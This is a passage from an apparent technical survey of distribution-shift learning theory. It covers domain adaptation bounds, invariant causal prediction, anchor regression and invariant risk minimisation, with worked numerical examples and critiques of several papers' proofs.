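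Ben-David and colleagues also analyse learners that have a few labelled test examples and train on a weighted error, α × test error + (1 − α) × training error. The weighted error differs from the true test error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so the contributions of d and λ both shrink as α approaches 1. However, the learner then relies more on the small sample of test examples.

### Impossibility theorems

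A better algorithm could not remove the need for such assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál proved that no algorithm can guarantee a low test error without test labels if it assumes only covariate shift and a small divergence, or only covariate shift and a small λ.

Suppose first that the divergence is large and the test inputs never occur in training. The earlier argument about two worlds with opposite labels then applies, so the learner's test errors in the two worlds sum to 1. Covariate shift still holds in both worlds, because no input has different labels in training and test. If H contains a perfect classifier for each world, λ is also zero in both.

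λ can be large even when the divergence term is small. Suppose the inputs are houses numbered 1 to 200 along a street, and let H contain the threshold rules, which give one label up to some house number and the other label after it. The training data are the even-numbered houses, all labelled 0, and the test inputs are the odd-numbered houses. Two threshold rules disagree on a stretch of the street, and the numbers of odd and even houses in any stretch differ by at most one, so the divergence term is only 0.01. Covariate shift holds again because no house is in both sets. But the odd houses could all be labelled 0, which makes λ zero, or all be labelled 1, which makes it at least 0.99. The training data and the unlabelled test inputs are the same in both cases.

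### Representations with the same distribution in both environments

The divergence term depends on the classifier's inputs, so changing those inputs can reduce it. Ganin and colleagues (2016) used this idea to design a training method, the domain-adversarial neural network. One part of the network turns each input X into a representation Z, and another predicts the label from Z. A third part, the discriminator, predicts from Z whether the input came from the training or the test environment. Training adjusts the discriminator to improve these predictions, and adjusts the representation to make them worse. The second adjustment is made by reversing the sign of the discriminator's gradient before passing it back to the representation. If the discriminator ends up no better than chance, the two distributions of Z should be close. Other methods are also designed to bring these distributions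 closer, but use different measures of distance.

Such training reduces two terms of the bound, the training error and the divergence, but it can raise λ. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example on the number line:

- Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½.
- Test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½.

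The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both environments, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every test input makes both sets uniform between 0 and 1, so the two input distributions match exactly. But inputs labelled 1 now lie above ½ in training and below ½ at test time. At each point, every classifier on the new representation is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so its two errors sum to 1 and λ rises from 0 to 1. The original problem satisfied covariate shift, but the representation merged inputs such as −0.3 and 1.7, which have opposite labels.

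Matching distributions can fail in another way in the two-bit model. Each bit, taken alone, has the same distribution in every environment, so matching distributions does not favour the stable bit. Like ERM, a method that does this would use the second bit because it gives lower training error. Invariant risk minimisation (2019) instead requires a stable relation between the representation and the label.

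Matching can also do harm when ordinary training would have worked. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* argues that matching is too strict a requirement when the environments partly overlap, and gives examples in which ERM on the training data alone does better. Suppose the training town has people of all ages and the second town has only pensioners. With enough data, an ordinary model already predicts well for pensioners. A representation with the same distribution in both towns cannot show whether someone is a pensioner, although age is a strong predictor of hip fractures. The learner cannot measure the error from discarding this information without test labels.

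### When label frequencies differ

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to any method of matching representations. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With M = (P + Q)/2 as the average of the two distributions,

d_JS(P, Q)² = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M).

Let D_Y be the distance between the label distributions in the two environments, and D_Z the distance between the distributions of the representation. The theorem assumes two classes, a label that the input fully determines, and one classifier on Z for both environments. If D_Y ≥ D_Z, then

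training error + test error ≥ ½(D_Y − D_Z)².

The proof applies the triangle inequality to the path from training labels to training predictions, then to test predictions, then to test labels. Within each environment, the distance between labels and predictions is at most the square root of the error. The distance between training and test predictions is at most D_Z, because the predictions are computed from Z. D_Y is therefore at most D_Z plus the two square roots, and rearranging gives the theorem.

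Suppose 10% of patients at the clinic used for training and 50% of those on the hospital ward used for testing have pneumonia. In the average distribution M, 30% of patients have pneumonia, so D_Y² ≈ 0.147 and D_Y ≈ 0.383. If the representation has the same distribution at both sites, D_Z is zero and the error rates at the two sites must sum to at least 0.073.

Counting gives a much stronger bound when Z has exactly the same distribution in both places. The classifier then flags the same share s of patients in each, so its error is at least |s − 0.1| at the clinic and at least |s − 0.5| on the ward. The two errors sum to at least 0.4, so a classifier that makes no mistakes at the clinic errs on at least 40% of the ward's patients. This holds even if pneumonia looks identical in both places and some other classifier could diagnose it perfectly from the X-rays.

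Equal label frequencies do not guarantee low errors. In the number-line example, half of the labels are 1 in both environments, so the theorem gives a lower bound of zero, but the errors sum to 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also write that when label frequencies differ greatly, reducing D_Z and the training error "will only increase the target error". This claim is stronger than what they prove. Better matching raises the minimum for the sum of the errors, but a classifier whose errors are well above that minimum can still improve in both environments.

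They trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer digit recognition between MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which differ in label frequencies. In the four transfers they plot, test accuracy rose for fewer than 10 iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept rising. This fits the theorem, but the datasets also differ in how the digits look, so unequal label frequencies may not be the only cause of the decline. The same pattern appeared in further experiments with artificially unbalanced data.

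One remedy is to match the distribution of Z separately within each class. Z would then have the same distribution for sick patients on the ward as for sick patients at the clinic, and likewise for healthy patients, while the overall distributions could differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) develops this approach. The test data have no labels to sort the patients by, so the learner has to estimate the new label frequencies, much as in the January clinic example.

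### A distance between causal mechanisms

A bound from October 2026 replaces the distance between inputs with a distance between the processes that generate the data. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, state that, with high probability,

test risk ≤ largest training risk + L × d_K + estimation error.

L limits how fast the final predictor's output can change with the representation. The estimation error includes error from finite samples and from any failure of the learned representation to satisfy the invariance that fits the causal structure.

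The distance d_K is based on causal kernels, which give the probabilities of all outcomes when a subset of the variables is set to given values. Two environments are compared by the largest difference between their kernels over all subsets, and d_K is this difference between the test environment and the closest training environment. In the bottom row of the table above, the inputs have the same distribution, but the mechanism that produces the second bit from the label has changed. The divergence term is zero there but d_K is positive, so the change that was previously included in λ now has a separate term.

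The proof does not justify the term L × d_K. Behnam and Wang assert without derivation that the representation shifts by at most a constant times d_K, and then drop the constant from the bound. Without the constant, the penalty can change even when no prediction does, which a correct penalty could not do. For example, multiplying the representation by 100 and making the final predictor 100 times less sensitive to it leaves every prediction the same but divides L × d_K by 100.

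Even with a repaired proof, computing d_K would require the causal kernels of the test environment. Estimating these takes either experiments in that environment or a known causal graph with data from it on all the relevant variables, including the label. Unlabelled inputs are not enough, as the bottom row of the table shows. Anyone with enough labelled test data to estimate the kernels could measure the test error directly.

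The bound could be more useful to someone who knows how the environments differ. If a hospital replaces its scanner, engineers may know that only the step from the patient's body to the image has changed. They may then be able to put an upper limit on the size of that change without any new diagnoses.

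## 2012–2018: causal mechanisms as the source of stable prediction

The distance-based bounds are useful only if some classifier does well in both environments, and they give no reason to expect that one exists. Causal accounts of prediction offer a reason. If an intervention does not change the target's structural equation, the target still depends on its direct causes in the same way, whatever happens to the other variables.

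In a simplified model of hip fractures, age lowers bone density and low bone density makes a fracture more likely. If a second town gives its pensioners a drug that strengthens bones, a 75-year-old there has a lower risk than a 75-year-old in the first town. A model fitted in the first town that predicts risk from age alone will therefore overestimate the risk in the second. But two people with the same bone density have the same risk in either town, because the drug changes the equation for bone density and not the equation for fractures. Age also causes fractures, but only through bone density, which the drug alters.

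### When the label causes the inputs

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) examines what causal structure implies for machine learning. It assumes that the mechanism P(effect | cause) contains no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. For example, the machinery that splices genetic transcripts may work the same way in several species even though their genomes differ.

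If the inputs cause the target, a change in the input distribution should produce only covariate shift. In many machine-learning problems, however, the label causes the input. For example, someone who writes a 7 first intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the image. Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting the label in such cases anticausal prediction. P(X|Y) is then the stable part, so a change in the label frequencies produces label shift, as it did for the pneumonia classifier in January. They recommend modelling P(X|Y) and using Bayes' rule to predict the label from it.

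In such problems, a predictor restricted to direct causes may have no inputs to use. No pixel causes the digit, so such a predictor can do no better than predict the average label. A useful stable predictor must then rely on effects of the label. The first bit in the two-bit model is such an effect, but its relation to the label is stable only because the label frequencies also stay fixed.

The independence assumption implies that extra unlabelled inputs should not improve predictions when the inputs cause the target, because P(X) then carries no information about P(Y|X). They may improve predictions in the anticausal case, where the target causes the inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues tested this on published results for 31 regression datasets. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets they classed as anticausal (p = 0.016, the lowest value their test can give with seven datasets).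 On the nine causal datasets there was no clear benefit (p = 0.65). However, they classified the datasets by their own judgement, and nine datasets are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The result also concerns unlabelled data from a single environment, so it is only indirect evidence that mechanisms stay the same under interventions.

### Invariant causal prediction

If the direct causes have a stable relation to the target, one can look for them by looking for stability. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into an algorithm for data from several environments:

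1. For every subset of the inputs, regress the target on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
3. Report the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

The user needs to know which environment each observation came from, but not which variables the interventions affected. The faster of the test's two versions fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments.

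The three-variable model, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, shows how the results depend on the environments. Let X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in the first environment, and let the noise in X₂ have variance 1. In the second environment, an intervention raises the variance of X₁ to 20, or the variance of the noise in X₂ to 4, or both. With enough data, the test gives these results:

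| Subset | Only X₁ changes | Only X₂ changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variables | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| X₁ | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| X₂ | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Reported causes | X₁ | none | X₁ |

When X₁ and X₂ both change, the regression on them fails because the best weight on X₂ falls from 0.91 to 0.71. When only X₂ changes, the target has the same distribution in both environments, so even the empty subset passes. The algorithm then identifies no causes, although X₁ is one.

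The algorithm may miss some direct causes, but it limits the probability of reporting a variable that isn't one. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every variable the algorithm reports is a direct cause. This is because the full set of direct causes is one of the subsets tested, and it passes with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the intersection of the accepted subsets contains only direct causes. The guarantee holds however many subsets are tested, because wrongly accepting other subsets can only shrink the intersection.

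The guarantee assumes that no intervention changes the target's equation, including its noise. In the original three-variable example, the variance of the noise in Y rises from 10 to 20 between environments. The errors from regressing Y on X₁ therefore also differ between environments, so every subset fails the invariance test and the algorithm returns no causes.

Peters and colleagues tested the method on measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary yeast and the deletion strains as two environments. To check a prediction that one gene affected another, they used the strain lacking the first gene, which they had kept out of the training data. The prediction counted as correct if the second gene's activity in that strain fell in the lowest or highest 1% of its values in ordinary yeast.

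Of the eight predicted pairs that could be checked, six were correct, while random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. Each rival method got one or two of its eight top-ranked pairs right. Eight pairs are a small sample, and the success rate depended on a rule that discarded genes for which no subset fitted well. With a looser version of the rule, 9 of 21 pairs were correct, still well above chance. But 6,170 genes and 1,479 deletions make about nine million possible pairs, and the method made predictions for very few of them.

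In another application, Peters and colleagues looked for causes of gaining a university degree among 4,739 American pupils. They split the pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college. Of 8,192 possible subsets of variables, 1,565 passed the test. Only two variables, test scores and whether the father lacked a degree, had effects distinguishable from zero at 90% confidence. Nobody knows the true causes, so the example illustrates how conservative the method is more than how accurate it is.

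The search takes a lot of computation because each extra variable doubles the number of subsets, and 30 variables give more than a billion. For the yeast data, the researchers first used an ordinary prediction method to pick ten candidate causes for each gene, then tested only subsets of up to three candidates. Such a shortcut weakens the guarantee because the first step may drop a true cause.

The variables must also be individually meaningful, as test scores and family incomes are. Such variables may include direct causes of the target, but no subset of the pixels in a photograph corresponds to a feature such as the shape of a cow.

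### From finding causes to predicting well

The reported causes can predict poorly. If all the training environments are identical, the empty subset passes the test, so the algorithm reports no causes and can only predict the mean. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) therefore keep the first two steps but change the third to choose, among the subsets that pass, the one with the lowest error on held-out training data.

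In the first column of the table, X₁ and X₂ together have a lower error than X₁ alone, so this method would choose the pair. The pair will predict poorly if the equation for X₂ changes for the first time in the test environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can exclude a variable only if that variable shifts between the training environments.

They used the method on the same yeast data to predict a gene's activity in a strain that lacked one of the input genes. The missing gene was a cause of the target in 39 problems and only correlated with it in 269. A regression on all ten preselected genes did well on the first group but made some severe errors on the second, because it relied on a gene whose activity no longer correlated with the target's. Always predicting the mean did comparatively well on the second group and worse on the first. The invariant subset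 gave reasonable predictions for both. On a dataset of school results, however, the method did no better than pooling all the data, which the researchers attribute to small differences between the schools.

### The minimax theorem and its proof

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also proved a theorem that is the best-known theoretical argument for predicting from causes. Let C be a set of inputs for which P(Y|C) is the same in every environment, such as the direct causes, and let S be the remaining inputs. Consider all environments with this P(Y|C), however C and S otherwise behave. By the theorem, no predictor f(C, S) has a lower worst-case squared error over these environments than m(C) = E[Y | C].

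To prove it, take any environment Q from this collection and build another, Q′, by shuffling the values of S between examples while keeping each C with its Y. The argument then has three steps:

- Q′ belongs to the collection too, because shuffling S does not affect the relation between C and Y.
- In Q′, S carries no information about Y. By the squared-loss identity, the risk of f is therefore at least the noise, which is the risk of m.
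- m ignores S, so its risk is the same in Q′ as in Q.

So for every environment in which m does badly, there is another in which f does at least as badly. The worst-case risk of f is therefore at least as high as that of m.

The first step of the proof relies on unlimited shifts because it requires the collection to include Q′, in which S has no connection to the target, as in the cow pictures with random backgrounds. The values of S need not be extreme. If the collection contains only milder changes, the conclusion can fail, as it did in the counterexample to Fokoué's theorem, where the regression that relied on X₂ had the lower worst-case risk.

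The theorem also assumes that P(Y|C) will be the same in the test environment. Training data can show that this relation was stable in the past but, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge, cannot establish that it will hold in the test environment.

The predictor that does best in the worst environment may not do best on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model like the three-variable one, but with X₂ ← gY + noise, where g varies randomly between environments. If g has mean zero, the causal rule does at least as well on average as a pooled regression. If the mean is not zero, this is guaranteed only when g varies enough.

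The result also depends on how many values of g the training data contain. Suppose g has mean 1 and variance 1, and the other variances are 10, 10 and 1 as before. If g equalled 1 in every training environment, the pooled regression would give X₂ a weight of 0.91, and its average risk in new environments would be 17.4, compared with 10 for the causal rule. With very many training environments, the pooled regression would give X₂ a weight of 0.32, and its average risk would fall to 6.8. So in this example the causal rule has the lower average risk only when training covers too few environments to show how much g varies. The causal rule always has the lower worst-case risk, because the pooled regression's risk grows without limit as g becomes more extreme.

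### Anchor regression and limited shifts

Most real shifts have some limit, and the best predictor then lies between ordinary regression and the causal rule. Rothenhäusler and colleagues developed a method for this case in *Anchor regression* (2018). An anchor is an observed variable that shifts the others without being affected by them, such as the label of the environment. When the anchors are environment labels, the method chooses the linear predictor that minimises

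(average variance of the errors within environments) + γ × (average squared mean error of the environments).

A predictor's mean error in an environment measures how far its predictions are systematically too high or too low there. At γ = 1 the two parts add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is the same as least squares. A larger γ penalises the systematic errors more heavily. In a linear model, the objective equals the worst-case risk over shifts that act in the same directions as those in training and are up to √γ times as large.

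This can be checked in the three-variable model. Suppose the two training environments are equal in size, and that an intervention adds 1 to X₂ in one of them and subtracts 1 in the other. The variances are again 10, 10 and 1. If X₂ has a weight of w, the best weight for X₁ is 1 − w. The errors then have a variance of 10(1 − w)² + w² within each environment and a mean of −w or +w, so the objective is

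10(1 − w)² + w² + γw².

In a test environment where the intervention adds k to X₂, the risk is 10(1 − w)² + w² + k²w². The objective equals this risk at k = √γ, and the weight that minimises it is w = 10/(11 + γ).

| γ | Weight on X₂ | Risk with no shift | Risk with a shift of 3 | Risk with a shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.83 | 0.97 | 7.22 | 70.4 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 5.00 | 27.8 |
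| 100 | 0.09 | 8.29 | 8.36 | 9.10 |
| Infinite ("predict X₁") | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The setting γ = 9 is best against shifts of up to 3, and γ = 100 is best against shifts of up to 10. The causal rule is never the best choice in the table, because some reliance on X₂ lowers the risk whenever the shifts have a limit. A small weight w reduces the first term of the risk by about 20w and adds only (1 + k²)w², which is the smaller amount for any k if w is small enough. With w = 0.01 and k = 10, the reduction is about 0.2 and the increase about 0.01.

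The analyst still has to choose γ, and the size of future shifts cannot be learned from the training data. Cross-validation picks the γ that does best on held-out training environments, so it can only prepare the predictor for shifts like those already seen. The protection also covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchors moved the training data. If no training environment had shifted X₂, no value of γ would reduce the predictor's reliance on it.

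*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) extends the method to models in which the target depends nonlinearly on the inputs, though the anchors and hidden variables still act linearly. It argues that when data come from varied sources, adding the penalty can improve almost any regression method, including random forests and deep neural networks. The model allows anchors to affect the target directly. If they affect it only through the inputs, and do not affect the hidden variables, they are instrumental variables, which are standard in economics for estimating causal effects.

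### When some causes are hidden

The minimax theorem needs a set of observed inputs with a stable relation to the target, and the direct causes may fail to provide one if some of them are missing from the data. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, a paper of January 2026, uses this to explain why predictors restricted to causes often do no better than ERM on real data. Its main example has a hidden cause H, an observed cause C and a proxy S, which is an effect of both:

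- Y ← H + C + noise
- S ← H − C + noise

H, C and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal rule "predict C" has a risk of 2, and half of this comes from H. Since S + C equals H plus noise, the best estimate of H is (S + C)/2. Adding this estimate to C lowers the risk to 1.5.

Whether the proxy still helps in a new environment depends on what has changed. Suppose the weights stay fixed at the values just given:

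| Change in the new environment | Risk using C only | Risk using C and S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| The mean of H rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to S | 2 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to H | 6 | 2.5 |

When H changes, the causal rule, which uses only C, loses more accuracy than the rule that also uses S, the proxy for H. The equation for Y is unchanged, but the relation between Y and C alone has shifted, and S reflects part of the change in H. If the mean of H differs between training environments, no subset of C and S passes a test for invariance. Including S makes predictions worse only when its link to H becomes too noisy, which happens here once the added noise has a variance above 2.

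For such cases, the paper's method chooses inputs based on a summary of each environment, such as the variances and correlations of the inputs. It fits one predictor for each candidate subset of inputs on the pooled training data and records how well each predictor performs in every training environment. A decision tree or similar model then learns which predictor to use for which summary. Computing the summary at test time requires only unlabelled inputs. In the example, noise on S makes S more variable without changing C, which suggests that the proxy may have become unreliable.

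That sign can mislead. C and S have the same distribution in the last two rows of the table, but relying on S lowers accuracy in one and raises it in the other, so no rule that uses only unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both. The method works when the environments include only one of the two changes, or when someone knows from other sources which is more likely. It also needs training environments in which the proxy has failed, because without them it has no examples of when to drop the proxy.

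The paper's two applications give it modest support. One uses 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with each of 730 days as an environment and four weather variables as inputs. The mean squared errors on held-out days were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| Least squares | 35.08 |
| Adaptive choice of inputs | 33.78 |
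| Adaptive coefficients | 30.37 |

Invariant causal prediction identified no causes in any of the five rounds of testing, so it predicted the mean. Cross-validation chose γ = 1 for anchor regression every time, which made it almost identical to least squares. Choosing the inputs for each day reduced the error by about 4% relative to least squares. Letting every coefficient vary with the day's summary reduced it much more.

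The other application predicts income from census records, with 51 regions as environments. The errors ranged from 0.613 to 0.617, a small difference compared with the variation between groups of regions. Adaptive coefficients were risky here when they used a fixed summary of the inputs. The summary for Alaska was far outside the range of the training regions, and the error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for the adaptive choice of inputs and 0.78 for least squares.

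Simulations of the example with H, C and S showed the same trade-off. When the training shifts were as strong as the test shifts and every input was relevant, adaptive coefficients had a lower error (1.81) than the adaptive choice of inputs (2.11). With eight irrelevant inputs added, the error rose to 3.02 for adaptive coefficients and 2.15 for the adaptive choice of inputs.

### A converse: low regret requires a causal model

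The minimax theorem shows that causal knowledge is enough for good worst-case performance. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether good performance under many shifts also requires such knowledge. They consider an agent that receives a description of each shift and can then choose a new decision rule. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the highest possible in the shifted environment.

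Low regret is a stricter requirement than low worst-case risk. In the three-variable model, the rule "predict X₁" has the lowest worst-case risk, but its risk in the training environment is 10, when 0.91 is possible. Only a predictor that adapts to each environment can come close to the lowest possible risk in all of them.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of shifts, an observer who knows the agent's utility function can use its decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that influence the utility. The model is exact if the regret is zero. For small regret, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

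A small example illustrates the proof. An agent guesses whether Y is 0 or 1 without seeing any inputs, and scores a point if it is right. In a share q of cases, someone sets Y to 0. In the rest, someone sets another variable, C, to 1, after which Y is 1 with an unknown probability p. Y is therefore 1 with probability (1 − q)p, so the best guess changes from 1 to 0 when (1 − q)p falls below ½. If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.8. Repeating this with C set to 0 shows whether C affects Y. An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 might change its guess anywhere between q = 0.3625 and q = 0.3875, but the estimate of p would still be between 0.78 and 0.82.

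The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The shifts must include interventions on each relevant variable and all random mixtures of these interventions, like the mixture in the example. The agent's decision must not influence the other variables that determine its utility, and the best decision must depend on the environment. The result also excludes a negligible set of models in which effects cancel out by coincidence. Even then, it shows only that the causal information can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, not how the agent learned or stores it. An agent that faces a narrower range of shifts, such as two years of weather in one city, may achieve low regret without a causal model.

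## 2019: invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction needs input variables that are individually meaningful, unlike the pixels of a photograph. Arjovsky and colleagues developed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to learn meaningful features from inputs such as pixels. The training data record which environment each picture came from, but include no causal graph or list of candidate causes. IRM searches for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is best in every training environment.

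In the cow and camel example, the probability that an animal on pasture is a cow differs between the two countries. The best classifier based on background therefore differs too, while the best classifier based on the animal's shape is the same in both.

### Why reweighting and matching fail

Arjovsky and colleagues first use the three-variable model, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, to explain why existing methods would not find the invariant features. The variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y, σ², is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Training on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of 0.94.

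Since the goal is a low worst-case risk, one might instead minimise the largest risk over the training environments. Proposition 2 of the paper shows that this only reweights those environments. The method minimises the largest value of Rᵉ(f) − rₑ, where rₑ is a constant that stops a noisy environment from dominating. This is the same as finding the smallest M for which some predictor f satisfies Rᵉ(f) − rₑ ≤ M in every training environment. Under standard regularity conditions, the solution of such a problem has a multiplier λₑ ≥ 0 for each environment, with

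Σ λₑ∇Rᵉ(f) = 0.

But this is also the condition for f to be a stationary point of the weighted risk Σ λₑRᵉ(f). Worst-environment training therefore produces a predictor that ordinary training could also produce with different weights on the environments.

In the three-variable model, the risk of any fixed linear rule is higher in the environment with σ² = 20. If every rₑ is zero, all the weight therefore goes to that environment, and the coefficient of X₂ is 0.95, slightly higher than pooling gives. If rₑ is instead the variance of Y, all the weight goes to the other environment and the coefficient is 0.91. Every other weighting gives a coefficient within this range. If σ² later falls to 0.1, the rule with a coefficient of 0.95 has a risk of 0.91, while "predict X₁" has a risk of 0.1.

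Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), extends the paper and describes this as a difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Reweighting averages the correlations found in training. A method that extrapolates would discard a correlation that varies across the training environments, even if it was strong in all of them.

Distribution matching fails in the same model because the variance of X₁ doubles between the environments, and a representation with the same distribution in both cannot keep X₁ unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues add that matching also fails when label frequencies differ between environments, as they did between the clinic and the hospital ward.

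Matching within each class avoids that problem, but fails if the mix of inputs changes between environments. Suppose 3s and 4s belong to the same class, and one environment has more 3s while another has more 4s. The images in that class then have different distributions, although each digit has the same relation to the label in both environments. For discrete inputs with noisy labels, the paper argues that almost any change in input frequencies would make this method reject every useful representation.

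### The definition and the objective

Let Φ be a representation, which turns the input X into features, and let w be a classifier, which turns those features into a prediction. (The paper also uses "classifier" for regression.) The composition w∘Φ applies w to the output of Φ. The representation Φ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if a single w minimises the risk Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every environment e in the set.

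With squared loss or cross-entropy loss, the best classifier depends on the expected value of the target given the features. The definition is then equivalent to requiring that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h]

is the same in any two environments for every feature value h that occurs in both. Distribution matching makes a requirement about the features alone, whereas this one is about their relation to the target. It is also weaker than the test in invariant causal prediction, which requires the whole distribution of the errors to be the same. X₁ fails that test in the three-variable model because the noise in Y changes, but it meets the new definition because the best coefficient is 1 in both environments.

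The IRM objective is to minimise, over Φ and w,

Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being an optimal classifier on Φ in every training environment e.

Without the constraint, IRM would reduce to ERM. Minimising the sum of the risks rules out useless solutions that meet the constraint. For example, a representation that is always zero meets it in the three-variable model, because the mean of Y is zero in both environments, but the resulting predictions have a total risk of 60. Using X₁ gives a total risk of 30, so the IRM solution uses X₁.

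The definition does not mention causes, but Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all the interventions they permit if and only if it predicts Y from the direct causes of Y, and that this predictor has the lowest worst-case risk. Arjovsky adds in his thesis that this holds only if the set of environments includes every permitted intervention. With fewer interventions, other predictors may be invariant too. Arjovsky and colleagues treat invariance as more basic than causation because some stable laws do not fit a causal graph. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, holds across experiments, but it is hard to say which of its quantities causes which.

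### From the constraint to a penalty

The objective is difficult to optimise because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. Every change to Φ changes which classifiers are best. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1, by replacing the constraint with a penalty. The learner then minimises

Σ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λD(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets the importance of invariance relative to accuracy.

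The squared distance between w and the best linear classifier for that environment is an obvious but poor choice for D. Let the representation be the pair (X₁, cX₂) and let w = (1, 0), which uses only the first feature. When c = 0, the representation contains no information from X₂ and w is optimal. For any other c, the least-squares weights at σ² = 10 are 1/11 and 10/(11c). The second weight grows as c shrinks because a smaller feature needs a larger weight to contribute the same amount to the prediction. The squared distance is therefore 0.826(1 + 1/c²), which grows without bound as c approaches 0, even though w is optimal at c = 0.

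A better penalty comes from the normal equations, which the least-squares weights satisfy:

E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY].

The squared difference between the two sides is zero exactly when w is optimal, and computing it does not require inverting a matrix. In this example it equals 100c².

| c | Distance penalty | Normal-equation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

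The distance penalty rises as c approaches the correct value, zero, then drops suddenly to zero at c = 0, so gradient descent would move c away from zero. The paper states that this penalty also tends to zero as c grows. In this model it tends to 0.83, but gradient descent would still move c in the wrong direction. The normal-equation penalty falls smoothly as c approaches zero.

That penalty has another loophole. If the learner multiplies Φ by 0.01 and w by 100, no prediction changes, but the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w and train only Φ. In principle, this doesn't rule out any predictor, because a change in Φ can compensate for any change in w. If w is fixed at (1, 0, …, 0), only the first feature affects the prediction, so Φ can return a single number, with w fixed at 1. Φ is then the whole predictor.

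It may seem odd that one number can reveal whether a representation with many features is invariant. For linear models, Theorem 4 of the paper justifies this step. Let v be the coefficients of a linear predictor. Some representation elicits v as an invariant predictor if and only if

v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment.

Under this condition, scaling all the predictions slightly up or down does not change the risk to first order. The condition gives one equation for each environment. With squared loss, the solutions of each equation form an ellipsoid that passes through v = 0. The intersection of these ellipsoids can have several separate parts, so the optimisation problem is not convex and the result can depend on where training starts.

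The last step replaces the normal equations with a derivative, which is available for other losses as well. IRMv1 minimises

Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ(dRᵉ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

If Φ has several outputs, as in classification with many classes, the same number w multiplies all of them. The learner estimates the derivative from small batches of data. Squaring a noisy estimate would make the penalty too large on average, so in the paper the learner multiplies the estimates from two separate batches instead.

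### The penalty in the three-variable model

For squared loss and a predictor f, the derivative is 2(E[f²] − E[fY]). The least-squares fit for the environment with σ² = 10 is f = (1/11)X₁ + (10/11)X₂. In that environment, E[f²] and E[fY] are both 19.09, so the derivative is zero. In the environment with σ² = 20, E[f²] is 37.36 and E[fY] is 38.18, so the derivative is −1.65 and its square is 2.73. The derivative is negative because multiplying every prediction by about 1.02 would lower the risk in that environment.

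| Predictor | Total risk | Derivative at σ² = 10 | Derivative at σ² = 20 | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares for σ² = 10 | 1.90 | 0 | −1.65 | 2.73 |
| Least squares on pooled data | 1.88 | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0.69 |
| Predict X₁ | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predict 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No other linear predictor has a penalty of zero. If X₂ has weight w₂, the derivative is σ²A + 2w₂², where A depends only on the weights. The derivative can be zero at two different values of σ² only if A and w₂ are both zero, and only the predictors in the last two rows of the table meet that condition. Of those two, "predict X₁" has the lower risk term.

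This works only if λ is large. The pooled regression has a risk about 28 lower than "predict X₁" and a penalty of 0.69, so it has the lower IRMv1 objective unless λ is above about 41. The predictor that minimises the objective gives X₂ a weight of about 0.23 at λ = 1,000 and about 0.055 at λ = 100,000, and the weight reaches zero only as λ tends to infinity. The paper's sample program weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

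### The guarantee for linear models

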